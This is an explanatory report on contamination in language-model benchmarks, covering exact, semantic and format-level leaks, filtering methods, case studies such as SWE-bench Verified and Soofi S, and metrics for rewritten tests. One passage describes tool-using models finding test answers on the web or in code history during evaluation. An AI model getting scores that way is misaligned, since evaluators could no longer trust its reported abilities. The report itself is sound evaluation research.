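# Contamination-Resistant Evaluation Pipelines for Language Models: Design Choices and Why They Matter

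## What contamination is and how an automated evaluation pipeline works

Contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes test items, or equivalent material, that raise its score above what it would earn on unseen problems. It became a practical concern once developers began training on much of the public web, where researchers also publish their tests. An evaluation pipeline automatically specifies what to measure, produces test items, collects answers from the model being tested (the target model), scores them and reports a result, and leaks can occur at every step.

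### Why test items have to be new

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In symbols, they minimise −Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). In post-training, they train it further on smaller datasets, such as questions paired with good answers, or tasks with rewards for correct results.

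Test items can enter the training data at either stage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat its problems, fine-tuning sets include questions modelled on it, and some developers add the items on purpose to raise their leaderboard scores. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely check for contamination.

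The standard way to test language models is much older than the models themselves. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as one simple trick: split the data in two, let developers do anything they like with the training part, and rank the models on the test part. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 arithmetic problems. The score is useful because it supports an estimate of how the model would do on problems outside the test, and that estimate holds only if the 100 were as new to the model as the rest. If the training data contained the 100 problems with their answers, recall could account for the whole score.

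*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with prior access to the answer key. An examiner cannot tell them apart by their scores, and with a language model there is usually no way to find out what the model has read. A model can also benefit from seeing the answers without memorising them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to students who saw the problems and solutions beforehand and do better whether or not they can recite them.

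SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three models reproduced either the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how much the exposure raised each model's score. OpenAI still considered the contamination serious enough to stop reporting results on the benchmark.

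### Exact duplicates, semantic duplicates and distribution-level exposure

One invented test item is "A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 25. The training data might have prepared a model for it in any of these ways.

| Kind of exposure | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The same two sentences about the baker, in bold type on a homework forum |
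| Semantic duplicate | "A library has 7 shelves of 12 books. Readers borrow 59. How many books remain?" |
| Distribution-level exposure | Thousands of other short word problems about shops, trains and marbles, each ending in a single number, but neither the baker nor the library |

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines an exact duplicate as a training text that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same logical core in different words, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, a word problem about a library and one about a bakery may share no long string of characters, yet both reduce to 7 × 12 − 59. Contamination through semantic duplicates is called soft contamination.

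A semantic duplicate can exist without anyone having copied the test. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its reference solution uses a stack. Spiesberger and colleagues found a documented function in a public training corpus that does the same job by recursion. Its author may never have heard of MBPP. Other semantic duplicates are derived from the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) mentions paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic data, all of which can stay in a corpus after a developer has deleted the original questions. A similar topic alone does not make a text a semantic duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the texts that most resembled the test items without duplicating them, its scores did not improve.

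Distribution-level exposure is training on many items that share the test's template, generator or task format, but not on the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a broad form of it that they call training on the test task. Developers do this when they mix question-and-answer templates into pretraining data or choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

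Among the 56 models in the study, those from after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same amount of computation, but the gap vanished once the researchers gave every model the same practice on the task. Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, help to rule out memorised items as the explanation. Newer models had no advantage in the benchmarks' usual format, which scores a model by the answer text to which it assigns the highest probability. The advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with the options listed. Since the questions had not changed, practice with the format is the more likely cause.

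Researchers disagree on whether this deserves the name contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say it does not: they regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and object only to comparing models that have had different amounts of it. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, do include it. They write the training data as a clean part plus a contaminating part D_con, and distinguish the cases by how D_con relates to the test set D_test:

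- Exact: D_con is a subset of D_test.
- Semantic: for each test item x, D_con holds some x′ with the same meaning.
- Domain-level: D_con comes from approximately the same distribution as D_test, as when someone splits one benchmark at random and trains on half.

In each case the symptom is Perf(f_con, D_test) > Perf(f_clean, D_test), where f_con is the model with the extra data and f_clean is the same model without it. In practice, f_clean rarely exists, so the two can rarely be compared directly.

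The dispute over what counts as contamination is partly about what the score is meant to show. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets a model reach the score by means other than the ability being claimed. For example, practice on a thousand school word problems is ordinary learning if the claim is that the model can do such problems, but it inflates the score if the claim is that the model can reason about quantities in unfamiliar situations.

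The border between semantic duplicates and distribution-level exposure is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Suppose the training data contain the baker problem with 9 trays of 14 rolls and 31 sold. Learning to solve this version would help a model a lot with the original, but it is also another draw from the same template. It makes sense to count it as distribution-level exposure, because a test that only changes the numbers will keep producing items like it.

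### The pipeline step by step

No standard specifies how to run an automated evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards institute NIST took comments until March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Most pipelines nevertheless follow the same steps.

**Specification.** The designer decides which attribute to measure and what kind of task to measure it with. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts, uses GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. The attribute is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Distribution-level exposure can enter at this stage, before any items exist, if the designer chooses a format such as four-option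 multiple choice, which many models have been trained on heavily. A benchmark's popularity has a similar effect, because developers who spend years trying to improve on it keep the techniques that suit it. Bean and colleagues argue that this effectively contaminates the test.

**Item production.** A person or program produces the questions and usually the reference answers. In the review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31.2% used items from a language model. Reused items may introduce exact duplicates. A writer model, a language model that composes the test prompts, may reproduce problems from its training data that the target model may also have been trained on.

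New items can leak too, if their sources are public. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. The questions never leave the laboratory, but web crawls include the reports. When knowing a report is enough to answer a question, the report works much like a semantic duplicate of that question. Similarly, predicting which gene causes a disease becomes a test of memory if the model's training data extend past the discovery.

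In the answering stage, the pipeline sends the items to the target model and collects its replies. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives the items and could use them in later training. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) therefore treats the time after deployment as a phase of contamination, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning.

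A model with tools can also find answers during the test itself, for instance on the web or in the version history of the code it has to repair. This spoils the score in the same way as contamination, but it falls outside the definition above because nothing entered the training data. Angulo and colleagues include it in their taxonomy as "acquired" contamination and add that it is specific to a single run. A benchmark's developer therefore cannot rule it out for everyone who later uses the benchmark.

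**Scoring.** A program compares the answers with the references, runs tests on submitted code, or has a second language model, called a judge model, grade open-ended text. If the reference answers are public, a model can learn them along with the questions, so some older benchmarks withheld them. A faulty scorer can also directly reward a model for having seen the material in training. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly ask for, so a programmer working only from the description would probably have failed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

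Publishing a benchmark at the reporting stage exposes the next generation of models to it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly new benchmarks spread into repositories, forums and derivative datasets, where developers can no longer reliably exclude them. Even an access-restricted benchmark can leak indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

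Reports also tend to omit information that readers need to judge the score. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, none of which addressed all five routes in the paper's taxonomy. The coders often disagreed, mainly about when a question applied, so the finer percentages from this audit deserve little weight. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short disclosure form to each score, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

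### Construct validity

A test can be free of leaks and still measure the wrong thing. The construct is the attribute a designer wants to measure, such as arithmetic skill, caution or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about that attribute. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can directly check how anxious or outgoing a person is.

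Even the question about the baker's rolls tests more than arithmetic. The model has to read English, know that selling rolls removes them, and give its answer in the form the scorer expects. The score does not show which of these a model failed at. The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result on them does not predict performance on large numbers. Of the benchmarks in the review, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, and about half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence for their construct validity. The sample comes from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests that companies have released outside those conferences.

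A benchmark with less contamination can still give untrustworthy scores, as SWE-bench Pro shows. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the prompt never gave. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Because some errors lowered scores and others raised them, nobody could correct for them by adding or subtracting a few points.

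Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to build in detection tests, keep some items permanently private, and check whether the source materials or similar data already occur in common training corpora. They urge particular care when a language model has written the items. Private items are the most familiar part of this advice and probably the most overrated. While they stay secret, copies and paraphrases of them stay out of the training data, but the library problem that somebody wrote independently can still get in, as can thousands of exercises in the same format. Searching the training corpora covers those cases, but few outsiders can do this for a model whose data are secret.

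### From fixed to regenerated tests

Work on contamination began with searches for text shared between training and test data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI checked GPT-3 by flagging any test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. A bug had left some known overlaps in place, and retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI compared scores on the full tests with scores on the unflagged examples and mostly found little difference. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), from DeepMind, warned that memorisation could help even with simple arithmetic in ways such a filter would not easily detect. Benchmark designers then tried to protect fixed tests by encrypting them, hiding the answers, or adding canary strings, which are unique markers that identify files to leave out of training and work only if developers cooperate. By 2024 many had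 turned to tests that change. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench kept adding recent questions, while DyVal used a program to generate new problems. In a 2025 survey, Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift from static to dynamic benchmarks and criticise the field's lack of agreed criteria for judging the dynamic ones.

A new test item can still be contaminated. If a program gives the baker fresh numbers every week, an exact duplicate of last week's item no longer supplies the answer, but practice on the template helps as much as before. If a writer model rewrites the same sum to be about a library, a search for matching strings finds nothing, but a model that learned the bakery version still has its advantage. Any design should therefore be judged by which of these it stops: exact duplicates, semantic duplicates or distribution-level exposure.

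## How leaked test material raises scores and why filters miss it

A leak can help a model recall particular answers or teach it to handle that kind of question. Researchers have measured both effects by deliberately contaminating models and comparing them with clean versions, which outsiders normally lack.

### Training on copies of a test

To study recall, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. They mixed 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the web text used for training. For the largest model, a single copy made up about one token in 5,000 of the training data.

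Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems solved hardly more of them than uncontaminated models did. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to nearly the maximum. Changing only the wording or only the numbers in the problems brought accuracy down to 0.04% or less, so the models had memorised the text and learned no mathematics from it. These models were far too small for competition problems and had little ability for the copies to build on, so a larger model might gain more from the same leak.

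A single copy did have a clear effect on the loss, which is the average of −log P(correct next token) over the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law for each number of copies R:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the computation used for pretraining. The last term shrinks towards zero as C grows, so E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean data the fitted value was 3.594, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 1 in 36. Almost every model trained with even one copy already had a lower loss than that. With 316 copies, E(R) fell to 0.0347, or a typical probability of 97%.

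Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one leaked copy of the test material can lower the loss more than infinite computation on clean data. The fitted curve supports this, but it is based on a handful of small models and extrapolated to infinite computation. A safer reading is that a leak lowers the loss long before it changes the number of problems solved.

Later training can hide a leak. Continued pretraining on fresh text raised the test loss of heavily contaminated models, because copies of the test became a smaller share of the training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training set lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more. Most of the fine-tuned models got better at problems with changed numbers, so they were learning something general while forgetting the memorised solutions. A drop in a benchmark score after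 fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model is forgetting leaked solutions.

### Why a long answer is harder to recall than a letter

Answering a multiple-choice question takes one token, and the right letter only has to be more probable than the other three, so a faint memory of the question may be enough. A worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and recall can fail at any of them. If a model reproduces each token with probability 0.99, it reproduces a whole 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

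Sampling temperature also affects how much leaked test material raises scores. This setting divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to its own probabilities. A memorised token with probability 0.6 appears every time at temperature 0 but only six times in ten at temperature 1. In the MATH experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the accuracy of lightly contaminated models and cut that of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

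The constant 0.99 is a simplification, because recall usually gets easier as each correct token narrows down which text the model is reproducing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at position t is approximately E + A·t^(−α), and the probability of reproducing a whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, every further token adds at least E to the sum, and the probability falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero, the outcome depends on α. For α ≤ 1, the sum keeps growing, so recall of a long enough solution almost always fails. For α > 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite a memorised solution of any length with a fixed probability.

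Free-form answers therefore protect a test against light contamination by exact duplicates, but not against a text that the model has seen hundreds of times. Schaeffer and colleagues also call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" that separates memory from ability. Their experiment could not show that ability survives a high temperature, because their models could not reason about these problems at all. The claim is still plausible, since a model that can reason has many routes to the right answer, while a memorised solution has only one.

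### Searching a training corpus for semantic duplicates

To find out how common soft contamination is, Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar vectors. For each test item, the researchers ranked the training texts by cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

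Two problems can have similar vectors without being equivalent, so a language model judged up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets for every test item, and a stronger model reviewed the pairs it flagged. The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a shallower search would have found far less contamination.

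The researchers describe these figures as lower bounds because they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates that people had labelled. But their definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts pose different problems that the same algorithm solves. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its match is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same procedure solves both if each 0 is counted as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a model that knows the procedure could still miss that step. The reviewing model's instructions were also looser than the study's definition, since they allowed it to accept a text that supplied the insight for a major part of the test problem. A stricter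 standard would lower the CodeForces figure.

The result for MBPP is less surprising because its exercises are very simple. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and the matching text is a one-line C function (an incorrect one, since C rounds 4/3 down to 1). Any large collection of code will contain simple functions like this.

The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long reasoning stories. But it found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a logic-grid puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

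### How filters work and what they miss

Most developers filter their data by comparing strings. Many use n-gram filters, which look for shared runs of n words. The filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13. The baker problem from the previous section has 18 words, and replacing "each" with "apiece" leaves no run of 13 intact, so a 13-word filter misses the changed version. The library problem shares only two consecutive words with the baker problem, "How many", so the filter misses it too.

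Substring matching instead looks for a shared run of characters, for example one 50 characters long. Near-duplicate hashing, usually with MinHash, compares whole texts. It treats each text as a set of short word sequences and estimates the overlap of sets A and B, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. A random hash function assigns a number to every sequence, and the probability that both sets have the same smallest number equals J. The share of many hash functions for which the smallest numbers match therefore estimates J without comparing the texts in full. The method works well for removing copies of a web page. But a test item inside a long document makes up only a small part of the union, so even a verbatim copy can fall far below a typical threshold of 0.8.

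Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
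| MinHash plus 13-word overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates probably understate the share of duplicates the filters would catch in raw web text, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated the corpus, which removed some of the duplicates that are easiest to catch. Still, the main reason for the low rates is that most of the remaining duplicates share an algorithm with the test item but very little text. Shortening the run of words that must match would not help much with those, and it would flag many harmless texts that contain a common phrase.

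Embeddings can find duplicates that share no wording, but no similarity score cleanly separates duplicates from other texts. In the Olmo data, between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. A filter set at that level would delete some harmless texts and miss the many duplicates with lower similarity. Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, found that paraphrasing or translating a test item was enough to get it past both n-gram and simple embedding filters.

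A language model that reads both texts does better. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two small classifiers on their judge's labels, and these caught 89% of MBPP duplicates and 84% of CodeForces duplicates in held-out pairs. The approach is promising for developers willing to pay for it, but they can't use it to filter out items from a private test, because they don't have those items. Published reports show little sign that developers use it. Among nine model releases from seven developers, every decontamination method described in any detail compared strings. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a semantic filter but did not explain it.

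### How semantic duplicates affect scores

To measure how leaked test material affects scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both. The clearest results came from MuSR's murder mysteries, in which a program builds a logic tree and a language model turns it into a long story with two suspects. The training examples included reasoning written by a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, with almost no difference between training on exact copies and training on new stories built from the same trees.

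Results differed on the other benchmarks. Training on duplicates of half the MBPP problems raised accuracy by 8.7 points on that half and by 7.2 points on the other half. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Exact duplicates of the puzzles did raise accuracy, although Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic test.

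A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP were semantic duplicates, which suggests a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000 training examples, for any one test item. To match this rate for MuSR, the researchers added four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. This table gives accuracy in per cent after ten passes through the data.

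| Model | Test items | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Duplicated half | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Other half | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Duplicated half | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other half | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Duplicated half | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Other half | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

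On the half without duplicates in the training data, the gain over clean data was 10 to 11 points for all three models. The Olmo result is the weakest of the three because there was no difference on those items after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model getting worse.

The rate of 4 in 10,000 also understates the total amount of contamination, because it applies to each item separately. The researchers duplicated 125 items at once, so one training example in 20 was a MuSR murder mystery. They took the rate from MBPP, whose exercises are widespread in code, but the corpus contained no natural duplicates of MuSR items.

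Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain on the other half shallow generalisation, which is distribution-level exposure in this report's terms. A retelling of one mystery is a semantic duplicate of that mystery, but for the rest of the test it is just another story from the same generator. Only the additional gain on the duplicated half, 3 to 6 points in this experiment, comes from semantic duplication itself. Replacing every mystery with a new one from the same generator would remove those 3 to 6 points but could leave the other 10 or 11.

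The study also reports that the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which would mean that the models had not become better reasoners in general. The evidence is thin. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. A model scoring so close to chance may become much better at reasoning before its score rises noticeably. The control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. Only MBPP had a closely matched control, the Python benchmark HumanEval, on which accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates. The researchers acknowledge that their controls were imperfect and recommend using controls on which the model scores well above chance.

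### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

Soft contamination can enter a real training run by accident, as happened with Soofi S, a model from a German research consortium. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) describes the model's pretraining. One of the datasets was supposed to contain English and German paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. That would have been deliberate distribution-level exposure, which other developers also practise.

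GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, has no training portion. Its publishers released all the questions in one file with the default label "train", and the team's software selected data by label, so paraphrases and German machine translations of the test questions went into the training mix. People outside the team noticed this when they examined the published training dataset.

The team had tracked benchmark scores throughout the run and seen nothing odd. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval showed a larger gain of 18.3 points that appeared uncontaminated. The whole dataset of paraphrases made up about 0.05% of the data in that phase. Nobody trained the same model without the GPQA items, so their contribution to the 11-point rise is unknown.

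Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores, removed the affected items from the dataset and began checking each benchmark's files against its original publication. This check addresses the actual mistake. They also introduced n-gram screening against their full set of tests, which will catch verbatim copies but is poor at catching paraphrases and even worse at catching German translations of English questions.

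### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it gave two reasons that are easy to confuse: contamination, which raises scores, and faulty tests, which mostly lower them, even for models that have never seen the benchmark.

The evidence on faulty tests came from an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details of the original fix. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so working solutions without a function of that name failed. Other tests checked for more than the task description covered. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description described one bug but the tests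 checked the fixes for three.

The 59.4% does not apply to the full benchmark because the audit selected tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks. If those 82 cannot be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can hardly score above 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

In OpenAI's contamination check, described in the previous section, Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to reproduce the validation pattern that the fix added and the line numbers where it belonged. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5 prompted the other models and had access to the solutions, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the solutions.

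The two problems make each other worse. Remembering the original fix helps most when the task description omits something the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, including the one with the unstated `edit_only` parameter. Better tests would make remembering the fixes less useful, but neither better tests nor rewritten task descriptions would remove the fixes from the public code that developers train on.

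Scoring errors can also be much larger than the effects of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program accepted only about 70% of MATH's reference solutions, and helped correct it. Soofi S at first scored 9.8% on a mathematics benchmark because the test settings cut off its longer answers, but scored 79.4% after the settings were corrected. A pipeline should run the reference answers through the scorer, which takes little effort, before anyone interprets a difference of a few points as evidence of a leak.

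### Why new wording is not enough

If a pipeline paraphrases every question in an old benchmark and the originals were in a model's training data, the new test consists of semantic duplicates of questions the model has trained on. Rewording removed the entire advantage that small models had gained from memorising MATH. Olmo 3, however, gained as much from training on a mystery with a different story as from training on the original. The models that people want to evaluate today are far closer to Olmo 3 than to a 344-million-parameter model that cannot do the problems at all, so paraphrasing probably protects a test less than the MATH result suggests. Controlled tests of rewritten benchmarks can measure how much protection it gives.

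A pipeline has to change what the model needs to work out. For example, asking how many trays the baker must fill to have 25 rolls left after selling 59 requires a different calculation from the original question, so a remembered solution no longer works. But it is still a short word problem with one number as its answer, and the MuSR results suggest that practice with a format can help more than having seen the items. Reducing that advantage means varying the type of task as well, which makes scores harder to compare between versions of the test. Evaluators have to estimate any remaining advantage separately for each model.

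## Rewriting the questions of an existing benchmark

The cheapest way to get fresh test items is to automatically rewrite the questions of a trusted benchmark. Writing good questions from scratch is expensive. GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000, and the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-level benchmark, set aside $500,000 for theirs. Rewriting a question takes a few calls to a language model, and the old benchmark supplies the subject matter and often the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 rewriting strategies and found none that both preserved the original test and removed the benefit of having seen it.

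### Changes that keep the meaning and changes that alter it

One item in ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, asks which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans. The correct option is that the Sun influences the formation of waves. Some changes keep the meaning, so this answer stays correct:

- A paraphrase asks which statement best outlines the Sun's impact on the oceans.
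- A translation puts the question and its options into French or Chinese.
- Reordering the choices moves the correct option from A to B.
- An added choice gives the model another wrong option, such as that the Sun generates tides directly.

Each of these rewrites is a semantic duplicate of the original. Angulo and colleagues count a leaked paraphrase or translation as a direct leak of the item, since keeping the item private would have prevented the leak. Chen and colleagues also count rewordings as contamination, but note that others disagree, because it is hard to tell whether a model that answers a reworded question is remembering or reasoning.

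Other changes alter the question's meaning, so a language model also has to supply a new answer. In "mimicking", the model writes a question in the same style about something else. For the ocean item, it wrote one about the Moon's role in tides. An "extension" tests the same knowledge in more depth, for example by asking how solar radiation, currents and temperature differences interact to affect the climate.

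*AdEval* (Yang, 2026) extends this second approach into a longer pipeline. A language model lists the knowledge points behind each question, summarises its main idea and searches the web for background. It then writes new multiple-choice questions, some of them at six levels from remembering to creating. One source question asks which regular expression (a pattern for matching text) is equivalent to `(a*+b)*(c+d)`. The pipeline used it to produce an easy question about which symbol means "zero or more repetitions" and a harder one that asks for a pattern matching any number of a's, then at least one b, then c or d.

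Language models tend to write easy questions, so AdEval adjusts the difficulty. A small model answers the new questions, and the pipeline rewrites some of them until the model's accuracy is within 5 points of its accuracy on the originals. The pipeline makes questions the model got right harder if the new test is too easy, and simplifies questions the model got wrong if the test is too hard. This matches the average difficulty for one model, but the new test may still be easier or harder than the old one for another model.

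Yang fine-tuned three small models on the original questions. Their accuracy rose by more than 20% on those questions but hardly changed on the new ones. Their perplexity on the new MMLU questions, which test knowledge of many academic subjects, still fell slightly, from 1.32 to 1.23. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the text it generates. Yang attributes the drop to distribution-level exposure, meaning that the models had become more familiar with the type of question.

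New answers also introduce errors. Three language models voted on the questions derived from MMLU and rejected 5.8% of them. One of the paper's own examples, the pattern of a's and b's, appears to have the wrong answer. The key gives `(a*+b+)(c|d)`, which does not match "abc" if a plus sign between two terms means "or", as it does in the source question. Another option, `(a*b+)(c|d)`, does match it.

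### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Earlier researchers mostly judged rewriting strategies by overall accuracy. Some counted a strategy as a success if a contaminated model scored lower on the rewritten test, but that does not show how large the drop should be. Others checked whether the score fell back to the model's score on the original questions before contamination. A model can get the same score by answering different questions correctly, so Sun and colleagues compare results question by question.

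Let D be the original benchmark and D^S the version that strategy S produces. M is a clean model, and M^D is the same model after training on D. R(M, D) is the list of M's results on D, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. H is the share of entries in which two lists differ. The two metrics are:

Fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D^S))

Resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D^S), R(M^D, D^S))

Fidelity shows whether a clean model gets the same questions right before and after the rewrite. Resistance shows whether training on the originals changes a model's results on the rewrites.

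| Model and test | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, originals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Clean model, rewrites | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Contaminated model, rewrites | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/5 |

The clean model scores 3/5 on both tests, but after the rewrite it now fails question 2 and solves question 4. Two of the five results differ, so fidelity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Contamination then changes the results on questions 2 and 3, so resistance is also 0.6.

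A rewriting strategy needs both high fidelity and high resistance. An unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 1 but no protection against contamination, while replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance but no longer measure mathematical ability. If both metrics are high, a contaminated model's results on the rewrites must be close to a clean model's results on the originals, differing on at most (1 − fidelity) + (1 − resistance) of the questions, which is 10% if both metrics are 0.95.

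For answers with partial credit, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing H with a correlation between the two lists of scores. A correlation would miss a uniform effect. If contamination raised every score by 0.2, the correlation would still be 1, and the test would appear perfectly resistant. The average absolute difference between the scores would be safer.

### How the study tested 20 strategies

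Sun and colleagues began with 14 models and tried to exclude any that had already seen the benchmarks. They used three checks:

- Min-K% Prob looks at the least probable tokens in a test item, because a memorised text should contain few surprises.
- The sharded rank comparison test checks whether a model finds the benchmark more probable in its published order than in a shuffled one.
- TS-Guessing hides a wrong option and asks the model to fill it in.

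Ten models with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters passed every check. The researchers tested them on ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and RepliQA (questions about invented people and places). They did not run the checks on RepliQA because it had only just come out and its facts are fictional.

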